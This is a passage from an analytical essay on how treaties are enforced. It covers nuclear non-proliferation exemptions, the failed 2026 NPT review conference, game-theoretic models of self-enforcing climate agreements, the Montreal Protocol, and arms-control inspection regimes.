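The complaint also covers states that strong powers have protected or favoured. Israel never joined the NPT, so the treaty does not oblige it to disarm. In 1995 several Arab members were unwilling to make their own commitment permanent by extending the treaty while Israel kept its weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the Middle East resolution, which helped to persuade them. Syria still refused to endorse the extension unless Israel joined, and Jordan accepted the extension but objected that the resolution did not clearly call on Israel to join. Rauf accuses the United States of citing the resolution for three decades while shielding Israel from pressure to comply with it.

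India's case is different because suppliers changed a rule for it. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 1995, the NPT's members endorsed this condition for new contracts. The United States began seeking an exception for India in 2005, and the suppliers granted one by consensus in September 2008.

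In return India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened the civilian plants to inspection, so supporters of the waiver could say that it gave the IAEA access to reactors it had not been able to inspect. Opponents replied that India had received the trade other countries got for giving up the bomb, and could now import fuel for its power stations and keep its own uranium for weapons. China afterwards sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the suppliers' group covered them. Because the group cannot punish a member, the exception the United States had obtained for India made it harder to resist China's exception for Pakistan.

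Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 agreement with Britain and the United States. American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium of the kind used in bombs. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from routine inspection while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as propelling a submarine. No state has yet used this provision. China says the transfer would violate the purpose of the NPT. The three countries reply that Australia will receive the fuel in sealed reactors, will not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, and will negotiate special arrangements with the IAEA.

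AUKUS is the weakest of these examples of privilege, because any state without nuclear weapons can use the provision it relies on. But a less trusted government could cite Australia's case to keep bomb-grade fuel away from inspectors. Rauf considers the existing safeguards inadequate for transfers of such fuel, but notes that the 2026 review conference hardly discussed the issue.

### The 2026 review conference

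The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft in the second week, much earlier than usual. In 2022, delegates had waited until the last week for a comparable draft (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Viet hoped to leave time for compromise, but delegations responded with many amendments that restated their national positions. When two full sessions were not enough to get through the preamble, he moved the talks into closed meetings.

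Viet then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the 17 May version to 45 in the 21 May version, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The table compares earlier drafts with the final draft of 22 May, using Elbahtimy's analyses and the United Nations' summary.

| Subject | In one or more earlier drafts | In the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Urgency of disarmament; criticism of larger and modernised arsenals | Call for "constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control |
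| American and Russian arsenals | Call to keep observing the limits in New START | Removed |
| Permanent possession | Statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not imply keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely | Removed |
| Risk of nuclear war | No first use; lowest feasible levels of alert; agreements to exchange data | Voluntary measures to reduce risk |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Human control over nuclear weapons | Discussion of emerging technologies in general |
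| American nuclear weapons in allied countries | Acknowledgement of a continuing debate | Removed |
| Scrutiny of the five | Interactive sessions on each state's national report in every review cycle | Private sessions, in the next cycle only |
| Nuclear testing | Support for the CTBT | Support for the CTBT |

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), who reported from the conference for a magazine that favours arms control, write in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball accuses the five of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics". The statement also notes that the draft did not even ask them to negotiate on disarmament, which Article VI has required since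 1970.

The last negotiations were private, so outsiders cannot always tell which government wanted a deletion, and the five disagreed about some of them. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and both Russia and China publicly regretted that the United States had not pursued a successor to New START. Two other paragraphs, one on North Korea's weapons and one on safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, were apparently deleted because Russia objected. States without nuclear weapons won one clear victory by defeating an American attempt to remove support for the test-ban treaty.

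By the last day the sharpest dispute was over a paragraph on Iran. It expressed serious concern about unresolved violations of safeguards agreements and ended by saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". No version satisfied both the United States, which insisted on naming Iran, and Iran, which refused to be named. Iran also objected that Viet had dropped earlier language about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

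Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced one of them to reject it publicly. He chose not to, saying he wanted to remain neutral, and announced that there was no consensus. The United States said it would have accepted the draft and accused Iran of holding the treaty's members hostage. It also proposed adopting the paragraphs on future reviews separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an objector.

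*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that three review conferences in a row had never failed before. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia alone rejected the final text, because of its references to the Zaporizhzhia plant, so the other members could blame one government and its war. In 2026 several governments were ready to block agreement, and Chatham House thinks another dispute might have made the conference fail if Iran had not. The central dispute also concerned the treaty's enforcement, since a nuclear-weapon state wanted to censure a member whose inspected facilities it had bombed.

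Elbahtimy found that even some of the treaty's traditional supporters cared little whether the weakened draft passed. Rifts among members are old, but Sethi and Samudra (2026) observe that the five used to hide them by presenting a united front and bringing their allies along. In 2026 the five could still unite against new obligations for themselves but not agree on what to say about a suspected violator, even though the case for exempting them rests on their willingness to enforce the rules.

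### Does the lack of disarmament encourage proliferation?

After the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five nuclear-weapon states it was "simply wrong" to assume that other states would keep their obligations if the five neglected theirs. Political scientists call this supposed connection between disarmament and non-proliferation "linkage". Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to collect every argument for and against it, and grouped them by five kinds of influence on governments: security, institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics, and psychology.

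Knopf describes two ways linkage might work. It is direct if the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals or policies lead another state to seek the bomb. India's leaders, for example, often cited China's nuclear weapons as a reason for having their own. Linkage is indirect if states that do not want a bomb make proliferation easier by withholding help in stopping others. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), a Belfer Center summary of the article, he considers unfairness the strongest reason to expect some linkage. People who believe someone has broken a bargain with them may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them, and governments may do the same when asked to accept stricter inspections.

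Sceptics reply that governments seek nuclear weapons because they fear particular enemies. A state whose neighbour is arming will not feel safer because Britain has retired some warheads. Some expect disarmament to increase proliferation, because allies that doubt American protection might want their own bombs. South Korea and Taiwan fit this explanation better than the critics' explanation, since both worked towards a bomb when they had reason to doubt that protection.

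The number of nuclear-armed states also gives little support to the idea that resentment directly leads states to acquire nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number was about the same in 2021 as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired them. Frustration over disarmament grew during those years. Scheinman lists other possible reasons why more states did not acquire weapons, including American security guarantees and cooperation between the major powers, so resentment may have had a small effect that these outweighed. Proliferation is also so rare that one or two more cases would make a large difference.

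Knopf concludes that neither side's argument holds everywhere. Disarmament may matter a great deal to a government whose rival is a nuclear-weapon state, but not to one worried about a neighbour without nuclear weapons. On balance, he expects visible commitment to disarmament to strengthen support for non-proliferation, though probably only modestly. He is also less worried about frightening American allies, because his research found that they judged American security guarantees more by their relationship with Washington than by the size of its arsenal. Knopf's article weighs arguments and proposes ways to test them, but it does not measure how much cooperation a given step towards disarmament would produce.

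President Obama's policy was a partial test. He endorsed a world without nuclear weapons in 2009 and signed New START in 2010, and that year's NPT review conference agreed on a final document. *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*, published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of former American official Christopher Ford, accepts that the atmosphere may have improved but finds no resulting change in policy. At a summit in Tehran in 2012, the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of its rights under the NPT.

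Knopf responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that states without nuclear weapons care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to keep some forever. Obama cut deployed weapons but also invested in modernising the arsenal, and the Senate did not ratify the test-ban treaty. Knopf's reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because supporters can always say that a concession failed because it was the wrong one. American ratification of the treaty would be a fairer test, since Knopf named it in advance as an especially strong signal.

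Inspections provide better evidence for indirect linkage. The IAEA's voluntary Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. Brazil has refused to accept it until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament, and Egypt has refused while Israel remains outside the NPT. Both may have other reasons too. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it has commercial and military secrets to protect. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force even though the promise of disarmament remains unkept, which suggests that resentment has obstructed inspections in some important countries but has not stopped them from spreading.

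The 2026 conference showed that a government can resent the exemption and still want violators punished. Ireland, speaking for a group of states that promote disarmament, criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for their inflexibility but also regretted that the conference could not record the IAEA's findings against Iran. Many non-Western governments would not censure Iran in a text that ignored the attacks on its facilities. They objected to selective enforcement, which cuts in warhead numbers would not fix.

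## The case for agreements that members gain by keeping

Defenders and critics of exemptions for strong states both assume that somebody has to punish violators. Many scholars of trade and environmental treaties start by asking why a government would want to keep an agreement at all. If each member does better by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating, the agreement is self-enforcing and needs no great power to police it. These scholars disagree about how much punishment it takes to make complying the better choice. Obligations that are easy to meet may take almost none, but deep cuts in emissions are expensive and may take more.

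### Do states comply anyway?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. Chayes and Chayes think nobody could prove this, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find it plausible because governments spend years negotiating treaties, join only those that serve their interests to some degree, and then hand them to officials who follow rules out of habit.

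Chayes and Chayes trace most violations to unclear rules, weak administration or the time it takes to change an economy. The world's main trade agreement, for example, prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers adopt nominally voluntary limits on their sales to the United States. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules. Weak administration explains many failures under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

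If these are the usual causes, clearer rules, technical aid and open reporting should do more good than sanctions. Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for flagrant cases. They also think scholars have overestimated free-riding, since most members keep complying when a few do not, just as a speed limit still works when some drivers slightly exceed it. But they accept that a serious violation by a major state might cause an agreement to collapse.

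The best example for supporters of such agreements involves a superpower, the Soviet Union. In the 1980s it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 km from the nearest border, although the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The United States stayed in the treaty, objected to the radar for years and made progress on further arms control depend on resolving the dispute. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar.

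American power played a larger part in some of their other examples. They cite U.S. pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, and Japan's acceptance of a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Persuasion worked in these cases, but the governments knew they might face consequences if they refused.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states usually comply with treaties but dispute the reason. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at their concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they may avoid any they would be tempted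 to break.

To allow for this, Downs and colleagues compare treaties by depth, meaning how far states depart from what they would have done without the treaty. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. To sustain a 5% reduction, the countries must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever can sustain a reduction of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The figures depend on the paper's assumptions.

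The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none. The next one, in 1979, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Later treaties made real cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues discount those cuts because the Soviet Union was collapsing, but that explanation fits the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles less well, since the Soviet Union lasted another four years.

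Trade gives them stronger evidence. Under the old trade rules, members authorised retaliation only once in almost fifty years, partly because the accused country could block it. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they also made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.

Both pairs of explanations apply to oil tankers, which used to discharge oily water at sea. From 1954 governments limited how much a ship could discharge, with little success. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied even though the tanks were costly. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about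 $20,000 a day. Both features mattered, because detection would have achieved little without a penalty, and ports could not have penalised violations without detecting them.

The disagreement is therefore only about demanding obligations. Downs and colleagues have the better argument about these, though they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They object that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes than about how to enforce agreements and resolve disputes.

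### Ten states and a costly cut

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied what states would agree to if no outside body could enforce a treaty. He concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why.

Ten equal states each decide whether to cut their emissions. A state that cuts bears a cost of 4, and every state, including the one that cuts, gains a benefit of 1.

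A state that cuts alone pays 4 for a benefit of 1. It would lose 3, so no state acts alone and all get 0. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 4, for a gain of 6. But if one state stops while the other nine continue, it pays nothing and gains 9 instead of 6, so every state would like to be the one that stops.

Suppose some of the states form a group and do what is best for the group as a whole. In a group of *k* members, each cut costs 4 and brings the members a total benefit of *k*, so the group gains from cutting only if *k* is more than 4. A group of four would break even, and we can assume it makes no cuts.

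A group of five is stable. Each member gains 5 − 4 = 1 but would get 0 if it left, because the remaining four would stop cutting. A group of six is not stable, because each member gains 2 but would get 5 if it left, since the remaining five would still find it worthwhile to cut. No outsider wants to join a group of five, since it already gets 5 without cutting and would get only 2 as a member.

The stable group therefore makes half the possible cuts. Its members gain 1 each and the outsiders gain 5 each, for a total of 30. The total would be 60 if everyone cut.

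In principle the members could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left. With nine members remaining, however, each would give up a gain of 5 in order to punish one defector. The defector might reasonably expect them to carry on. A more believable penalty has to come from outside the emissions agreement, for example from trade. Let *T* be the loss that the members' tariffs cause a state outside the group. When all ten are members, leaving is worth 9 − *T* and staying is worth 6. Staying is better if:

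9 − *T* < 6, so *T* > 3.

The threshold of 3 is the cost of a cut minus the benefit the state gets from its own cut, and it is the same for every group larger than five. The table uses a tariff loss of 3.5.

| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving, no tariff | Gain from leaving, tariff loss of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 (the other four stop) | 0 or less |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
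| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5.5 |

Without a tariff, only the group of five stays together. With a tariff, members do better by staying than by leaving at every size shown, and outsiders do better by joining, so the group grows to ten.

The size of the stable group depends heavily on the cost of a cut. If a cut cost 2, the stable group would have only three members, even though each state would gain 8 if all ten cut. If a cut cost 9, all ten would stay, but each would gain only 1. So without penalties, broad membership is easiest to get when it brings the smallest gains. Other versions of the theory are even less hopeful than this example. The basic model allows no more than three members, according to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a working paper from the research network CESifo.

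It is also a simplification to assume that the tariff loss is the same for any size of group, because one country's tariff hurts an outsider less than nine countries' tariffs do. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.4. Five members can then impose a loss of only 2, which is too small to persuade any outsider to join. Once there are eight members, the loss is 3.2 and the remaining states join. Such a club has to reach a critical size before its penalties work, so it matters a great deal whether the largest markets join at the start.

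### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, applied the same reasoning to real economies in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He first worked out what countries would do without an agreement. In his simplest model, the efficient carbon price equals the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a country that considers only its own interests sets a price equal to that damage multiplied by its share of the world economy. Ten countries with equal economies would each charge a tenth of the efficient price. Given countries' actual sizes, the average is about 12% of the efficient price.

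Voluntary groups did little better. With ten identical countries, the model produced five separate pairs, and the average price rose only to a fifth of the efficient level. The pairs are smaller than the stable group in the ten-state example because Nordhaus assumed that each further cut costs a country more than the last.

His proposed club has a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, which members can reach through a tax or tradable permits. Members charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so unlike the European Union's carbon border charge, it does not depend on the emissions from making each product. Members therefore avoid the difficult job of calculating those emissions.

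Nordhaus tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. With a fairly low tariff, most regions joined if the price was $50 or less. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a 3% tariff with a $25 price strongly encourages outsiders to join.

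In earlier results that Nordhaus presented, a majority of regions joined the club at a carbon price of $25 or $50, but fewer did at $75 to $100, according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't increase the harm that the tariff does to outsiders. In the ten-state example, raising the cost of a cut from 4 to 6 raises the necessary tariff loss from 3 to 5. The club therefore reduces but does not remove the conflict between depth and membership that Downs and colleagues described.

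The model assumes that each government maximises its country's economic welfare. Nordhaus acknowledges that it leaves out ideology, party politics and short-sightedness, and he calls the club an idealised blueprint. Real governments would have to agree on the carbon price before they could penalise countries for not charging it. The tariffs would raise prices for the members' own consumers and would break existing trade commitments unless WTO members changed the rules.

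The most serious objection to broad trade penalties is that they may provoke retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that climate treaties need enforcement but doubts that such penalties can supply it. He argues that a penalty has to be severe enough to change a country's decision, but that more severe threats are usually harder to believe. A country that considers the agreement unfair may respond with its own tariffs and start a trade war. Governments that fear the penalties may also weaken the agreement beforehand to avoid them.

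Trade threats have nevertheless worked against the United States. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges found them illegal. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the 2000 presidential election. The retaliatory tariffs were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before the 2004 election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs just before the deadline.

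Barrett explains why this is hard to copy. In a trade dispute, the injured country imposes the penalty and gains directly if the offender gives in, whereas Kyoto's main penalty relied on a country punishing itself. A country that emits too much harms everybody a little, so nobody has as strong a reason to bear the cost of punishing it. The European Union also had a market large enough to worry an American president, which few others have. Even the WTO's procedure depended on American cooperation. The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so that body stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

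### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a global agreement that changed what both rich and poor countries did. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC use to half its 1986 level by the end of the century, and in 1990 to end it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* credits the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer.

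The treaty bans trade between members and non-members in the chemicals and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out could lose its supplies and its export markets, much as a state outside an AI agreement might lose access to advanced chips. Barrett reports that, as of 2008, members had never had to impose these restrictions because the threat was enough. Other countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a trade ban, factories could move to non-members and sell their goods back, and members would lose the business without saving the ozone layer.

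The ban was also narrow. The treaty's drafters had planned to cover products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but experts found this impractical and members dropped the idea. A similar measure for carbon dioxide would have to cover almost everything that countries trade, since nearly all production uses energy.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries easier limits at first, but they eventually had to meet the same limits as rich ones. From 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries covered developing countries' extra costs of compliance, and it had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India, which had objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, joined the protocol within two years of the decision to create the fund. Unlike the NPT, which gives a permanent privilege to five strong states, the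 protocol gave a temporary one to poor states and bound the United States from the beginning.

Cheap substitutes made this easier. The companies that produced CFCs were also the best placed to develop replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Avoiding the large damage from ozone loss had only a modest cost. In the ten-state example, reducing the cost of a cut from 4 to 1.5 would lower the necessary tariff loss from 3 to 0.5. If the cost fell below 1, every state would cut without any agreement.

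For this reason Downs and colleagues counted Montreal as a shallow treaty. They noted that most of the early reductions came before it took effect, and quoted Barrett's 1994 view that the treaty might not have improved much on what countries would have done separately. By 2008 Barrett thought the treaty itself had "made a huge difference", though he still called the starting conditions unusually favourable. The two judgements are partly about different periods. Rich countries had good reasons to make the first cuts anyway, but it is harder to believe that developing countries would have given up CFCs as quickly without the fund and the threat of losing trade.

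Members later used the same design in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products. The amendment also has a trade measure that depends on enough countries joining. Barrett and colleagues (2024), writing in Project Syndicate, recommend narrow agreements of this kind because each new member increases the pressure on countries that have not joined. Barrett would divide the climate problem into separate treaties for particular gases and industries. This could make progress where substitutes exist and trade penalties are practical, but it leaves carbon dioxide from burning fuel, the hardest part of the problem, without an equally good tool.

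### When the largest state is too costly to punish

In the ten-state example, states were equal and members paid nothing to impose a tariff. To see what happens without those assumptions, suppose three of the ten states merge into one large state, leaving seven small ones.

The large state has three cuts to make, at a total cost of 12. Every cut, whoever makes it, is now worth 3 to the large state because it has three times as much to protect. Its own cuts therefore bring it 9, so making them leaves it 3 worse off. A tariff loss above 3 would still be enough to change its mind. A small state needs the same loss, but the large state's economy is three times the size, so the loss is only a third as large relative to its economy.

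Punishing the large state may do the small states much more harm, however, because it buys more of their exports and can retaliate against all of them. Its three cuts are worth 3 to each small state, or 21 to the seven together. If they would lose more than 21 in a tariff war, they do better to leave the large state alone, even if they are certain it would give in. If they think the chance of success is only one in two, they should not accept losses of more than 10.5. A short tariff war that secured decades of cuts could still be worthwhile, but only if the small states expected the large one to keep its word afterwards.

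A large state that expects no punishment will stay out, because it gets 21 from the seven small states' cuts without joining and would get only 18 if it joined (30 in benefits minus 12 in costs). The small states can still gain by cutting without it. Each receives 7 and pays 4, for a gain of 3 instead of the 6 it would gain if the large state joined. As long as the small states can punish one another at little cost to themselves, the threat of losing more than 3 to tariffs keeps each of them in.

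In this example, the agreement would therefore survive with seven of the ten possible cuts, even though its largest state free-rides and is exempt in practice. But if there were two such large states and both stayed out, only four small ones would remain. They would gain nothing by cutting, and the agreement would collapse.

Paying the large state to join would cost less than fighting it. A payment of just over 3 units would cover its loss, and each small state would contribute less than half a unit and receive benefits of 3. But every small state would prefer the others to pay, and voters might object to subsidising a country richer than their own. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided that objection because its money went to poor countries. Cheaper technology would avoid both problems. If the cost of each cut fell from 4 units to below 3, the large state would gain by cutting its own emissions,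 even if no one could punish it.

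## Whether inspections reach the strongest states

Penalties and rewards work only if members know who has kept an agreement. This is fairly easy to tell with tariffs, but governments that break weapons agreements try to hide it. Inspectors check states without nuclear weapons far more closely than the five nuclear-weapon states. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, the strongest states of their time, let each other's officers search missile bases and watch factory gates, because each got the same access in return.

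### Safeguards in a state without nuclear weapons

By May 2023, 182 states had agreements placing all their nuclear material under safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. Each of these governments first declares what material it has and where, and supplies the designs of the plants that handle it. Plant operators then keep accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. Inspectors read the records, measure the material themselves and ask about any difference that measurement error cannot explain. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it.

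The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, or within three months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it could go into a bomb, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235 and the target is a year. Some critics think the thresholds are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

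Accounting works least well at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors there depend much more on cameras, seals and their own continuous presence.

None of this helps if a government builds a second, undeclared set of plants. Iraq passed its routine inspections in the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same research centre that the inspectors visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. Under it, governments also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces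 of uranium or plutonium. They still need the government's permission to enter, which Iran has refused at its bombed sites.

### What the five nuclear-weapon states accept

The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from safeguards, but all five have signed voluntary-offer agreements. Each government offers some facilities, and the IAEA selects which of them to check. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the five accepted some of the inconvenience of inspections because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

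The agency selects very few sites. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists the sites where the agency applied safeguards or that held safeguarded material in 2019.

| State | Facilities |
|---|---|
| China | Power reactor, research reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | Fuel fabrication plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | One storage facility |
| United Kingdom | Enrichment plant, two storage facilities |
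| United States | One storage facility |

The American agreement covers all nuclear facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance", and the US government decides which these are. Since the agreement took effect, the government has listed more than 250 commercially licensed facilities as eligible for inspection, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The IAEA had inspected twelve of them by 2020. When negotiators were drafting the Additional Protocol, many states without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept it. The United States agreed but kept the same national-security exclusion, according to the State Department's analysis of the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

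These inspections reveal almost nothing about the five states' arsenals. A country that may legally build bombs has little reason to secretly take plutonium from its own inspected store, and some of the agreements let it withdraw material openly. The IAEA therefore has good reason to send its inspectors elsewhere. The gap in coverage is mainly a fairness issue today, but it would become a practical problem if the five agreed to stop making material for weapons. Inspectors would then need access to military plants that were not designed for inspection.

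### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no privileged class of members. Every party must destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia and the United States had the largest stockpiles. Under OPCW supervision, Russia had destroyed its declared weapons by 2017, and the United States by 2023. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country. Inspectors can arrive at short notice, and the suspected state may not refuse them (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

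The United States has reserved a practical exemption from inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not grant. The 1998 act implementing the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The Senate had already insisted that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A refusal would breach the convention, but the United States could veto any Security Council penalty for it.

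How much this matters is hard to judge, because no member requested a challenge inspection anywhere in the convention's first 25 years. Governments have been reluctant even when they accused a strong state of using chemical weapons. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had done so in Ukraine, yet by that November there had been no official OPCW investigation of Russia, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*

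The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information, since the visits would have taken foreign inspectors into American drug companies. American officials also argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes and has many legitimate reasons to do so. More intrusive visits might have answered that objection, but they would have increased the concern about proprietary information.

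### Mutual inspection of missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much more inspection when both had to submit to it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, about two thirds of them Soviet.

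Teams first checked each government's figures by visiting the declared sites, 133 in the Soviet Union and its allies' territory and 31 on the American side. They later watched the missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits to look for hidden ones. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

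New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carries. So on some visits, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

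| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 2011–2026 |
| Annual inspection quota for each side | 20 short-notice visits at first, later 15, then 10 | 18 |
| Permanent monitors | Up to 30 at one plant in each country | None |
| Inspections carried out | 851 by the United States, 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors | 328 by the two sides together |
| Last inspections | 2001 | 2020 |

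The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the treaty's ban on missiles continued. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. Extending the inspections beyond 2001 might not have settled the dispute, because they covered sites connected with the older missiles.

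New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended American inspections, claiming that the United States was obstructing Russian inspectors. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty. He objected to admitting American inspectors while, he said, the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Both governments promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but they could no longer count each other's warheads on site.

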